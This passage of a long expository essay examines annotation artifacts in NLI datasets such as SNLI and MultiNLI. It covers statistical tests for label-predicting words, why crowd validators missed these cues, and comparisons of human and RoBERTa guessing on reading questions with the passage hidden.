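With no bias this probability is one half, and it rises to 1 as $r$ does. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the result, not that people write this way. With three labels, if the writer rejects both unwanted labels at the same rate, the formula becomes $1/(3-2r)$. In SNLI, 84% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions, which would correspond to an $r$ of about 0.9, as if writers had discarded nine in ten of the "sleeping" hypotheses they thought of that were entailed or neutral.

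The test for a cue compares the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, $\hat{p}$, with the share $p_0$ expected if the word carried no information:

$$z^* = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation over $n$ occurrences. For SNLI, $p_0$ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so an ordinary 1% threshold would have flagged hundreds by chance. They therefore divided the 1% by the number of words. A word then counts as an artifact only if the share of its occurrences with one label is at least about five standard errors above one third.

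For "sleeping" in Poliak and colleagues' counts (108 occurrences, 88% of them in contradictions), this gives

$$z^* = \frac{0.88 - 0.33}{\sqrt{(1/3)(2/3)/108}} \approx 12$$

The much rarer "opposing" scores only 3.2, so the $z$-statistic takes account of rarity without the arbitrary correction that pointwise mutual information needed.

### Why more data makes the cues easier to detect

Collecting more examples from the same writers doesn't reduce their bias. The expected value of $\hat{p}$ stays the same, but the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $z^*$ keeps growing. The word "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in the larger part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used. The share of contradictions is slightly lower there, at 84%, but $z^*$ is about 45.

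It follows that any bias, however slight, will eventually become detectable. With two labels and a threshold of five standard errors, the formulas above give these approximate numbers:

| Chance of rejecting an unwanted example ($r$) | Share with the favoured label | Occurrences needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 220 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 9,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 1 million |

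A person could spot a bias like the one in the top row by reading a few dozen examples, but nobody could find the one in the bottom row that way, however many they read.

Gardner and colleagues found far more artifacts in SNLI than the earlier word lists had suggested, and many were less visible. The words with the highest $z$-statistics were "for" and "to" for neutral, and "there" for entailment. These very common words are only moderately associated with a label. Many fewer words passed the test in a random 24% of the training data.

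Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models pick up such cues. They gave single words as input to a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that had been trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$-statistics against the 50 with the lowest. The probability that the model assigned to the label was higher for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, which is about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

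A high $z$-statistic shows that a word's link to a label is not due to chance, but with enough data even a trivial link will produce one. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), a classifier found a real statistical signal in synthetic data for training language models, but an experiment on trained models detected no corresponding change in how much they relied on shortcuts. The paper recommends running both kinds of test before redesigning a dataset.

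The theory also explains why correcting items one at a time may not help. Some researchers try to remove cues by making small edits to existing items and relabelling them. Under strong simplifying assumptions, Gardner and colleagues show that this works only if the edits change the label about half the time. If every edit reverses the label, a word that appeared more often in positive reviews can appear more often in negative ones after editing. They found this pattern in edited reviews from the movie site IMDb, where every edit had changed the label. Each edited review could be perfectly good on its own, but the words were about as predictive as before. In a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, edits typically changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer.

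### Whether every predictive word is an artifact

Under Gardner and colleagues' assumption, almost any word can count as an artifact. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that this is too broad. He imagines reviews made of a food, a verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious". If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" is clearly an artifact, because it predicts a positive review even though changing the food wouldn't change the sentiment.

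The word "delicious" predicts a positive review because people write "was delicious" more often than "wasn't delicious". The verb and the adjective would both carry no information about the label only if reviewers used negation in exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. Failing to do so isn't bias under any reasonable definition. A realistic grammar would impose many more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects datasets that meet them all to be extremely rare. He concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful.

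Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a similar distinction using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a movie review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the text. When Joshi and colleagues removed such features from a model's internal representation, the model's performance fell significantly.

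Like "not", "sleeping" can determine whether a hypothesis is a contradiction. If "standing" replaced "sleeping" in the hypothesis about the man inspecting a uniform, the hypothesis would no longer be a contradiction. Training a model to disregard the word would therefore be a mistake.

These are good objections to a general rule about language, but they are weaker against applying the test to NLI. As *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) points out, knowing only that "nobody" appears in a pair tells a reader nothing about whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Whether a word is necessary is a fact about one item, while the $z$-statistic describes the whole collection, so "sleeping" can be essential to every pair that contains it and still be equally common under all three labels, as it is in set A. People write reviews whether or not anyone collects them, so "delicious" has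 a natural tendency to be positive, but pairs of captions and hypotheses exist only because someone commissioned them. SNLI's builders already chose to make the three labels equally common, and they could reasonably have wanted a word like "sleeping" to be equally common under each label too.

Even then, a cue doesn't make a dataset worthless. Poliak and colleagues say that words specific to one label don't invalidate an NLI dataset and aren't surprising, since people also repeat one another's answers when psychologists ask them to list the properties of everyday things. Gardner and colleagues themselves allow exceptions outside NLI. For instance, they say that in English a phrase beginning with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have", and they don't count this regularity as an artifact.

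The test can also miss cues because it checks words one at a time. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example in which the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the test flags none of them. Yet a model could memorise the word pairs without learning what "not" does, and then wrongly call "not very good" positive. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) notes the same limitation.

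Balancing can be extended from single words to pairs and longer combinations, but Schwartz and Stanovsky show that a dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text would leave a model with nothing to learn. They also doubt that training data should be fully balanced, because that would remove useful default knowledge, such as that elephants are taller than zebras. When checking a test set, a clean result for individual words isn't enough, because a hypothesis-only model can combine words and so find cues that the $z$-statistic misses.

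### What an SNLI validator could have counted

Roughly 30 trusted workers validated SNLI pairs. They supplied four labels for each of 56,951 pairs, or about 228,000 labels in all, so each worker labelled about 7,600 pairs on average.

About a third of those would have been contradictions, and Gururangan and colleagues found "sleeping" in 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. An average validator would have seen the word in about 80 contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak's counts give 83, and Poliak and colleagues' counts give a little over 70 if they come from one of SNLI's 10,000-pair sets, as the size of the counts suggests. The next table scales Proebsting and Poliak's counts for several words down to 7,600 pairs.

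| Word | Usual label | Pairs with the word | Pairs with that label | Standard errors above one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 99 | 83 | 10.7 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 34 | 31 | 7.3 |
| asleep | contradiction | 30 | 25 | 5.7 |
| couch | contradiction | 27 | 22 | 5.3 |
| tall | neutral | 24 | 20 | 5.3 |
| favorite | neutral | 10 | 9 | 3.7 |
| Humans | entailment | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

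These figures are estimates because Bowman and colleagues' annotators did unequal amounts of work, and some labels may date from before the restriction to trusted workers. Someone who labelled only 500 pairs would have seen five or six contradictions containing "sleeping", while the busiest validators would have seen well over 80.

Still, the items an average validator checked contained enough evidence for five of these seven words to pass Gardner and colleagues' strict threshold. A list of recurring words and their labels would have been enough to show, without a formula, that captions mentioning sleeping people were nearly always false.

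Without a list, the pattern would have been harder to notice. Contradictions with "sleeping" would have come up about once in every 90 pairs, and validators worked in batches of five. If the order was random, an average validator would have seen two of them in the same batch only about twice in the whole job. Otherwise, the validator would have had to remember a pair from about 18 batches earlier to notice the pattern.

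A tally would also have revealed only a small part of the problem. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, a solver who used only the cue "sleeping" would beat random guessing by about one percentage point. Hypothesis-only models beat random guessing by more than 30 points on SNLI because they combined many cues, including slight ones like "for" and "to" that few readers would think to count.

Validators missed the faint cues because a distribution is hard to see in a single item. That doesn't explain why there is no record of anyone mentioning the obvious ones, such as the sleeping people. One report about them might have been enough to make the builders, who had the whole corpus, count its words.

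## Why cooperative validators had no occasion to look for shortcuts

A validator who noticed that false captions often described sleeping people had no particular reason to mention it. Validators had to choose the right label for the pair on the screen, and a repeated idea didn't make any label wrong. Nobody asked them how they had reached an answer or whether one hypothesis resembled another.

### What validators stood to gain

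Validators saw both sentences, and SNLI's premises average 14 words, which take three to four seconds to read. Skipping them would have made validators much less accurate, since even a classifier trained on half a million hypotheses without their premises got about a third of its answers wrong. It would also have been risky, because Bowman and colleagues had already caught some workers guessing and restricted the task to workers they trusted.

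Skipping the premise would have saved only a few seconds per pair, but more than seven hours over the roughly 7,600 pairs that an average validator labelled. Because Mechanical Turk pays by the task, this gave validators a motive to skip it, at least if they didn't mind being wrong. They probably kept reading because they wanted to do the job properly and to keep it.

MultiNLI's $1 bonus for matching the researchers' labels gave validators little reason to read the premise and no reason to report a pattern. Williams and colleagues had labelled only one percent of the pairs, so a perfect validator earned an extra cent per pair on average. Someone who judged by the hypothesis alone might have matched 55% of the time instead of 89%, losing about a third of a cent per pair but saving five or six seconds. At that rate, reading the premise would have earned roughly $2 an hour.

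Validators would also have had trouble learning the cues. Neither paper describes telling them the intended labels, though MultiNLI's workers may have been able to infer some from their bonuses. Validators would have had to read the premises of many pairs and label them correctly before they could learn that "sleeping" went with contradiction and use it as a shortcut.

### How training a classifier differs

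A classifier in training gets the label of every training item, and the training procedure changes its weights in whatever direction lowers its error. A simple linear classifier has one weight for each combination of a word and a label. The usual measure of its error over $N$ items is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of item $i$. Let $w_{jk}$ be the weight that connects word $j$ to label $k$, and $n_{jk}$ the number of training items that have both. The slope of the error with respect to that weight is

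$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\,:\,j \in x_i} p(k \mid x_i) - n_{jk}\Big)$$

The sum is the expected number of items with word $j$ and label $k$ under the classifier's current probabilities. If the actual number is higher, the slope is negative and training raises the weight.

The word "sleeping" occurs in 1,747 hypotheses in the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak counted. An untrained classifier gives each label a probability of one third, so it predicts about 582 contradictions among those hypotheses. The actual number is about 1,470, so training raises the weight between "sleeping" and contradiction until the predicted number matches the actual one. Changes to the weights for other words in the same sentences also contribute to the rise in the predicted number. Training adjusts the weights for every word in the vocabulary this way at once, however faint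 the word's link to a label.

A cue is also more useful to a solver that is bad at the task. Someone who reads that a man is inspecting a uniform already knows he isn't asleep, so it doesn't help them to know that "sleeping" usually goes with contradiction. Bowman and colleagues' classifier was much worse than people at comparing sentences. It scored 50.4% on SNLI when it had only the two sentences' lengths and the overlap between their words, and 78.2% with features for particular words and phrases.

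SICK, the dataset whose validation format SNLI borrowed, provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of people in these two situations. In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) describe a contest they organised with it. Ten crowd workers had rated each of its roughly 10,000 sentence pairs. Eighteen teams then entered systems that predicted the entailment labels, and the organisers ranked them by accuracy. The organisers wrote that several systems "deliberately exploit ad-hoc features" of the dataset, such as its heavy use of negation. One team also tried using the order of the sentences' ID numbers, though not in its official entry.

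The teams found these weaknesses partly because they were judged only on accuracy. They also had thousands of labelled pairs and computers to search them, so the contest can't show how much of the difference came from incentives and how much from information.

### Shared instructions

Validators may also have missed the cues because they had learned the task from much the same instructions as the writers, so the cues looked normal to them. The dataset papers document part of this. Bowman and colleagues write that SNLI's validation instructions were similar to those for writing. Williams and colleagues based MultiNLI's validation instructions on the writing prompts, and recruited writers and validators from a single organised group, 387 of whom contributed.

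Parmar and colleagues found in 14 other datasets that instructions shape what people write. The patterns in those datasets were easy to pick up because they were only two to four words long and workers had seen about eight examples on average.

The examples in the instructions may have influenced validators as well as writers, but this is a guess. If SNLI's validators saw the example about the two dogs in a field, then "The pets are sitting on a couch" was their model of a false caption, and they would have expected other hypotheses like it. But Parmar and colleagues studied only writing, and nobody seems to have tested whether validators with different instructions would have found such hypotheses odd. They might not have, since most readers wouldn't find a negated hypothesis formulaic, whatever instructions they had read.

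### What the silence shows

SNLI's writers had an optional field for reporting problems. The reports its builders mention concerned faults in particular pairs, and a correctly labeled pair containing the word "sleeping" has no such fault. The SNLI and MultiNLI papers don't mention any debriefing or survey of the validators, or any comments about the repetition that workers may have made in emails or on forums.

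The lack of published reports is stronger evidence that validators noticed nothing if a validator who noticed a cue was likely to report it and the builders were likely to publish the report. Suppose the chance of both happening was one in a hundred. Even if all 30 of SNLI's validators had noticed a cue, the probability of no published report would be $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. If the chance was one in ten, that probability would fall to about 4%, and the lack of reports would be good evidence that at least some validators had noticed nothing. The real chance is unknown, but one in a hundred seems more plausible because nobody asked about patterns. In that case, the lack of reports is very weak evidence.

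Problems that are obvious in a single pair also reached the published corpus. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, found slurs and crude stereotypes among SNLI's hypotheses. One writer was given a caption about Muslim worshippers walking towards Mecca and, when asked for another caption that might be true, wrote that they were terrorists. Validators may never have seen these pairs, because they checked only a tenth of the corpus. But the corpus's builders also handled the captions, and anyone who read that one could see the problem without statistics.

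Later researchers have asked annotators for their reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compares two NLI datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, whose annotators explained their labels. One annotator reasoned that a man could have several contact numbers, but that the one in the premise was probably his only one because it was connected to his business. The paper sorts explanations into eight categories, including coreference, syntax and logic. All of them concern how the two sentences relate, and none covers resemblance to other items. One would expect people to explain a label for a single pair this way, so the explanations don't show whether annotators had also noticed patterns across pairs.

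### Whether validators used the cues themselves

Validators may also have picked up the cues and let them influence their votes without realising it. Someone who had labelled dozens of hypotheses about sleeping people as contradictions might have started choosing that label after only a glance at the premise. Since the cues point towards the label the writer intended, this would have raised agreement, and part of the kappa of 0.70 would reflect the artifacts.

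The published figures limit how far this could have gone. Suppose that a share $f$ of the votes in SNLI came from people who looked only at the hypothesis and did as well as Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which was right 67% of the time. Suppose also that everyone else was always right. About 89% of votes matched the gold label, so

$$0.67f + (1 - f) = 0.89$$

and $f$ is one third. If careful readers sometimes made mistakes, as they surely did, the share is smaller. It would also be smaller if people were worse than the classifier at using the cues. So most validators must have been reading the premises most of the time, though the calculation can't rule out that cues tipped the balance in doubtful cases.

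Agreement was almost identical on SNLI and MultiNLI, which is another reason to doubt that cues raised it. If they had, agreement should have been lower on MultiNLI, where the cues are much weaker and the premises are longer and harder. However, MultiNLI also had different workers, a bonus and better-tested instructions, any of which could have kept agreement from falling.

Validators' agreement on each label doesn't match how easy the label is to predict from the hypothesis either. Potts (2020), in a notebook for his Stanford course, trained a simple classifier on the words of SNLI's hypotheses. It correctly identified 72% of the entailments, 63% of the contradictions and 61% of the neutral pairs, but validators agreed most on contradictions.

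There is some evidence that annotators use surface features of a different sort. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied 100 newer labels for each of 450 MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the original five votes had agreed. In one pair, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty. The hypothesis repeats this and adds "said the report", although the premise doesn't mention a report. Strictly speaking, the pair is neutral, but 97 of 100 people called it an entailment. Annotators also tended to choose entailment when the two sentences shared most of their words.

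Some pairs consisted of two questions, which can't be true or false, so the task's definitions gave little help. For "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", 59 people chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that they based their choices on the substitution of unrelated words.

These annotators had passed several rounds of screening and training, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. But seeing word overlap requires looking at both sentences, so a hypothesis-only model can't use it as a cue. The pairs were also chosen for their low agreement, which makes them a poor guide to how people label clear pairs. Jiang and de Marneffe caution that it is hard to be certain what annotators have in mind.

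Better evidence could come from the easy and hard items that Gururangan and colleagues separated. Validators who relied on cues should have agreed more, and answered faster, on the easy items. No published study seems to have compared people's agreement or speed on the two groups. Anyone could compare agreement for MultiNLI, since the released development data include each validator's vote, but the MultiNLI paper lists no field for response times.

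Even a clear difference in agreement would be hard to interpret, because the hard group probably contains more ambiguous pairs, and people disagree about those whether or not they use cues. A better test would use pairs in which the cue suggests the wrong label but the premise makes the right one obvious, such as a premise about a man snoring in a hammock with the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." If people were slower or less accurate on those than on equally clear pairs without a cue, they would probably be relying on the cue.

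### How close researchers came

The researchers who built and studied these datasets had better opportunities than the validators to find the shortcuts, and several of them nearly did.

*Illinois-LH* (Lai and Hockenmaier, 2014) describes the system that won the entailment part of the SICK contest. One of its features recorded only whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody". Used alone, this feature gave an overall accuracy of just 61%, but it identified 86.4% of the contradictions. The complete system, with well over a hundred features, identified 77%. Lai and Hockenmaier explained that most of SICK's contradictions involved explicit negation, and treated this as useful for building a system.

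The organisers saw it as a flaw to control for in future versions of the dataset. They had produced many of the contradictions by rule, for instance by turning "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" into "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish". The negation could be in either sentence, so the cue was not necessarily in the hypothesis alone.

Bowman and colleagues knew about this. The SNLI paper cites the section of the contest report that discusses negation, and says that SICK's "partly automatic construction introduced some spurious patterns into the data". It then presents SNLI as a corpus in which people wrote every sentence and label. They may well have thought that human writers would solve the problem. The writers' reuse of sentences showed that people can be repetitive too, but the researchers treated it as rule-breaking and addressed it on the FAQ page.

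Two more hints came from their classifier, whose accuracy rose from 71.6% to 78.2% when they added features that paired two-word phrases from the premise with phrases from the hypothesis. They took this as a sign that the classifier was learning to recognise "structures like explicit negations and adjective modification". Both structures are also cues to the label in SNLI. Some of the gain may still have come from comparing the premise with the hypothesis, since each added feature used both.

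Bowman and colleagues were also struck by how quickly the classifier learned. With only 100 training examples, it did better than the version without words. One of its most heavily weighted features was the combination of "playing" in the premise and "outside" in the hypothesis, which they explained by noting that most of the scenes are outdoors. If so, a hypothesis containing "outside" is likely to be true whatever the premise says, and Gururangan and colleagues later listed "outside" among the five words most strongly associated with entailment. Bowman and colleagues even wrote about models using lexical cues to "shortcut" an inference, but they meant cases where this led to a wrong answer.

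Nobody reported running the classifier on its hypothesis features alone, but the result would have been roughly that of the hypothesis-only classifier in Potts's 2020 notebook, which scored 65.3% on SNLI's development set. That classifier took less than five minutes to train and test, so computing time can't have been the obstacle. The builders had compared their models with each other and with always guessing the most common label, but they apparently didn't think to remove the premise.

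Leonid Keselman, the student in Potts's course, did think to look for shortcuts in 2016. Potts connects his finding to a class exercise in which students had noticed that certain words appear more often in the hypothesis than in the premise of an entailment pair. Poliak and colleagues acknowledge Keselman's unpublished project as an independent discovery of their result.

Rudinger and colleagues came close to finding the artifacts in 2017. They applied pointwise mutual information, the statistic Gururangan and colleagues used to find the cues a year later, to SNLI as a whole and to each label separately. But they were looking for stereotypes, so they measured how strongly words in the premise were associated with words in the hypothesis. They found, for instance, that premises about women were associated with neutral hypotheses about gossip. To find the artifacts, they would have had to measure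 how strongly words in the hypothesis were associated with the label.

Rudinger, Van Durme and their coauthor noticed some of the writers' habits. Writers who needed a false caption often replaced a person's nationality or race with another, and the request for a caption that "might be true" seemed to invite stereotypes. The researchers also noted that some forms of bias may be detectable only in aggregate statistics. Rudinger and Van Durme later wrote the hypothesis-only paper with Poliak.

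### Publishing incentives

Kaushik and Lipton suggest that academic publishing discouraged researchers from looking for shortcuts. They speculate that a paper introducing a dataset may be more likely to get into a conference if it leaves out ablations that make the dataset look easy. An ablation removes part of a model or its input to see how much that part matters, and a hypothesis-only baseline is one example. Reviewers also tend to want new model designs, so a paper about a model may do better with an appealing story about why the model works than with experiments that could undermine that story.

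This is plausible, but Kaushik and Lipton offer it as speculation and say they don't mean to blame the people who built the datasets. Some builders did look for shortcuts. The builders of Who-did-What, the news dataset with missing names, removed questions that a solver could answer by choosing the name mentioned most often. The builders of the Children's Book Test ran simple models on the questions alone, but didn't publish the same test for their best model.

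There is no sign that anyone ran an experiment that revealed SNLI's weakness and then withheld the result. The dataset's builders published several ablations, and Bowman later co-authored a paper that exposed the weakness. Incentives could still have influenced which experiments the builders thought were worth running. By 2018, incentives also encouraged researchers to look for shortcuts, because finding one in a popular dataset had become a way to get a paper published.

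## What people can guess when the passage is hidden

If SNLI's validators had been asked to label hypotheses with the premise hidden, they would have had a reason to look for clues in the wording. Nobody seems to have published a test of people on NLI hypotheses alone, so it is unknown whether the validators would have found the cues. The best evidence about people comes from reading tests, which researchers have given with the passage hidden since at least the 1960s.

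### Reading tests without the reading

By the early 1970s, education researchers were checking whether the questions in major reading tests required reading the passages. They called this property passage dependency. It was later the subject of a long dispute over the SAT, the American college-entrance test.

In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments with 197 college students. Students who never saw the passages scored well above chance. Among them, those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be the ones that ordinary test-takers found hard. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading section substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.

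*Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993) tried questions of the kind planned for the revised 1994 SAT on verbally able students at eight secondary schools. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, 350 students answered without the passages and were compared with 10,000 others who had taken the new test in trials. The 350 beat chance but did worse than the students who had read the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. The comparison probably understates the benefit of reading the passages, since the able students would be expected to beat the larger group if both had them.

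Powers and Wilson also asked the students how they had answered without the passage. Most often, the students chose answers that were consistent with the other questions, or used all the questions and answers in a set to work out what the passage was about. These strategies worked better than the others. Afterwards, half the students thought skipping the passage might help if time was short, though most still recommended reading it.

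Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, defended the SAT by studying how people answer reading questions without the passage. People guessed more answers correctly when they saw more questions about the same missing passage. Seeing more questions also raised the correlation between how often people guessed a question correctly and how often readers of the passage got it right. Freedle and Kostin argued that people look for a coherent theme with or without the passage, so the correlation doesn't show that the test measures the wrong thing. They concluded that the SAT was probably a valid reading test.

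Katz's group had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, where they called the high correlation between scores with and without passages their more important finding. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* later reported that people could still do much better than chance on the revised test, and classed more than 60% of its questions as flawed. The correlation doesn't settle the dispute, because good readers would probably do better both with and without the passages, whether or not the questions were flawed. Even so, students who can answer a question without the passage don't need to read it.

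The SAT results also suggest that a researcher testing whether people can use the cues in SNLI's hypotheses would have to show each person hypotheses from different captions. A person who saw all three hypotheses for one caption could often reconstruct the caption. In the bamboo item, a reader could guess from the hypothesis about a woman providing for her family that the photograph shows her selling sticks, and so that the hypothesis about not taking money is false.

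### People and a trained model on the same questions

In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) compared people with a language model on questions from two reading datasets, RACE and OneStopQA. RACE's questions come from English exams for Chinese school students, so crowd workers did not cause its weaknesses. The researchers built OneStopQA from 30 *Guardian* articles and designed its questions to be hard to answer by guessing.

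Every OneStopQA question has one right answer and three kinds of wrong answer. One misinterprets the relevant part of the passage, another draws on a different part, and the last has no support in the passage but sounds plausible to someone who hasn't read it. For example, one paragraph is about a special exemption that lets Bolivia's indigenous people chew coca leaves, and the question asks for the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The answers are:

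- regulating international policy on drugs (right)
- discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves (a misinterpretation)
- discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution (from another part of the passage)
- negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers (unsupported)

Someone who hadn't read the paragraph could probably rule out the two answers about Bolivia, because an international convention is unlikely to concern a single country, but the answer about extradition would be harder to rule out.

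Berzak and colleagues used 1,296 question-passage pairs, half from each dataset, in three experiments on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, with different people in each. In the first, people read the passage and answered the question. In the second, they read everything and judged whether the question had exactly one right answer, which is close to what a validator does. In the third, they saw only the question and its four answers, and guessed.

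Each guesser did two easy practice questions and then four real ones, two from each dataset, and earned a bonus for every correct guess. After each guess, they found out whether they were right and saw the correct answer and the passage. The researchers excluded anyone who got a practice question wrong, and collected guesses from three valid participants for each pair. That took 972 people. (The paper prints 792, but its total of 2,916 people across the three experiments implies 972.)

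The model was RoBERTa. For the tests with missing text, Berzak and colleagues trained it with the same parts missing. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| People, no passage | 39.3 | 31.9 |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa, no passage or question | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| People, whole item | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa, whole item | 82.9 | 86.0 |

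The figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly different scores for people's guessing, 39.5% and 32.1%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

People can guess answers without the passage, at least on RACE, where they beat chance by 14 points, about two thirds of RoBERTa's margin of 22. On OneStopQA they beat it by only 7 points, compared with RoBERTa's 12. Later models have scored higher without the passage. One trained by Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, scored 59.1% on RACE++, an extended version of RACE.

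In the second experiment, three judges found a different, serious fault by reading whole items, as validators do. All three agreed that 18.3% of the RACE questions had no single right answer, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA. To learn how easy the same questions were to guess, Berzak and colleagues had to hide the passage from other people recruited in the same way.

### Which questions each could guess

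People and RoBERTa both beat chance, but they did it on different questions. Both guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE questions and 12% of the OneStopQA questions. Berzak and colleagues call this overlap fairly small, but they don't compare it with the overlap that coincidence would produce. The scores in the table are enough to work that out. If a person's success on a question had nothing to do with RoBERTa's, both would be right on

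$$0.393 \times 0.471 \approx 18.5\%$$

of the RACE questions, and on 0.319 × 0.372, or about 11.9%, of the OneStopQA questions. These are almost exactly the reported figures. On RACE, people guessed correctly about 38% of the time when RoBERTa was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong.

The overlap would have been larger if people and the model had relied on the same weaknesses. Suppose that a solver can work out the answer to a share $k$ of the questions without the passage, and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

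$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

On RACE, this gives a $k$ of about 19% for people and 29% for RoBERTa. If RoBERTa could work out every question that people could, both would be right on about 26% of the questions in RACE and 16% in OneStopQA, including lucky guesses. The reported overlaps are well below this, at 18% for RACE and 12% for OneStopQA.

The paper doesn't explain how it combined several people's guesses at the same question. If it counted each guess separately, multiplying the accuracies is the right comparison. If it counted a question as guessed only when at least two of three people were right, coincidence would produce an overlap of roughly 16% on RACE and 9% on OneStopQA, assuming all questions were equally easy to guess. The reported overlap would then be slightly larger than coincidence would produce, though still small.

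Berzak and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had picked up statistical regularities in its training questions and answers that people find hard to spot at test time. The model's results on RACE support this. It scored 40.0% from the answers alone, about as well as people who also had the question. It got about two thirds of its margin over chance without seeing the question, when ordinary knowledge could help less.

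People seem to have relied more than RoBERTa on what they knew about the world. With the passage hidden, they chose the unsupported but plausible answer on OneStopQA 27.5% of the time, compared with 23.9% for RoBERTa. When people could read the passage, they chose that answer only 2.2% of the time. The difference between people and RoBERTa is small, but we would expect it if people were choosing the answer they thought was likely to be true.

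Models can also use world knowledge. Raina and colleagues attribute their model's success without passages to such knowledge, and give the example of a question about a charity for which "sick children" is the obvious answer. It is therefore probably too simple to say that the model exploits patterns while people use knowledge, though that may describe part of the difference in this experiment.

World knowledge would help less with SNLI's cues, because a guesser would have to know how the writers worked or have seen enough of their sentences to learn the patterns.

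### Four questions against 88,000

The no-passage version of RoBERTa was trained on far more questions than the participants saw. It learned from the 87,866 questions in RACE's training set, with the right answers marked. Each participant had two practice questions and four real ones, only half of which came from RACE. By the last guess, a participant had seen the right answers to five questions, enough to understand the task but not to learn which kinds of answer tend to be right.

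The experiment therefore measured what people could guess with the knowledge they already had. RoBERTa had already learned its regularities in training, and people could hardly have spotted them during the test. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) contrasts people, who reason about examples one by one, with models, which can find patterns that recur across them. That is a fair description of how people usually work, but a test with four questions per person can't show whether they could learn to find such patterns too.

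Nobody appears to have trained real people on SNLI in the way Srikanth and Rudinger imagine training a student, who sees only half of each problem. A test as short as Berzak and colleagues' would reveal little. In Proebsting and Poliak's counts, "sleeping" appears in about 1.3% of hypotheses, so someone who labelled four of them would have only about a 5% chance of seeing the word. Someone who labelled 1,000 and was told the right label each time would see it about 13 times, usually in contradictions. With a bonus for correct guesses, many people would probably notice this pattern, and they would probably notice the link between negation and contradiction even sooner.

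People would also have an advantage over a classifier, because a researcher could tell them how the dataset was made. If they knew that each writer had to produce a true caption, a possible one and a false one, they could imagine doing the same job. They might guess from the start that "Nobody is outside" was the false caption and that one with a motive in it was the possible caption. SNLI's validators may have been well placed to make such guesses, because they knew the writers' task from their own instructions.

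People seem less likely to match the 67% accuracy of Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which could also use the faint cues. If their margin over chance were the same fraction of the classifier's as it was of RoBERTa's on RACE, they would label about 55% of SNLI's hypotheses correctly. This estimate is rough, because the RACE guessers could use their knowledge of the world but had no time to learn, while trained SNLI guessers would have time to learn but could not use that knowledge. Still, even a score well below the classifier's would have been enough for SNLI's builders to see that something was wrong.

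### Asking for a guess before the reading

Berzak and colleagues used human guessing to improve OneStopQA while writing it. In a pilot on Prolific, 96 people worked through each article, with 32 people for each question. Participants first saw a question with its answer choices and guessed. They then read the paragraph on the next page and answered the same question again on a third page, where the paragraph was hidden.

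The researchers marked a question as guessable and in need of revision if more than 60% of people chose the right answer before reading the passage. After people had read it, the researchers considered a question possibly faulty if fewer than 50% answered correctly and too easy if more than 95% did. They also marked a wrong answer for attention if more than 30% of people chose it at this stage.

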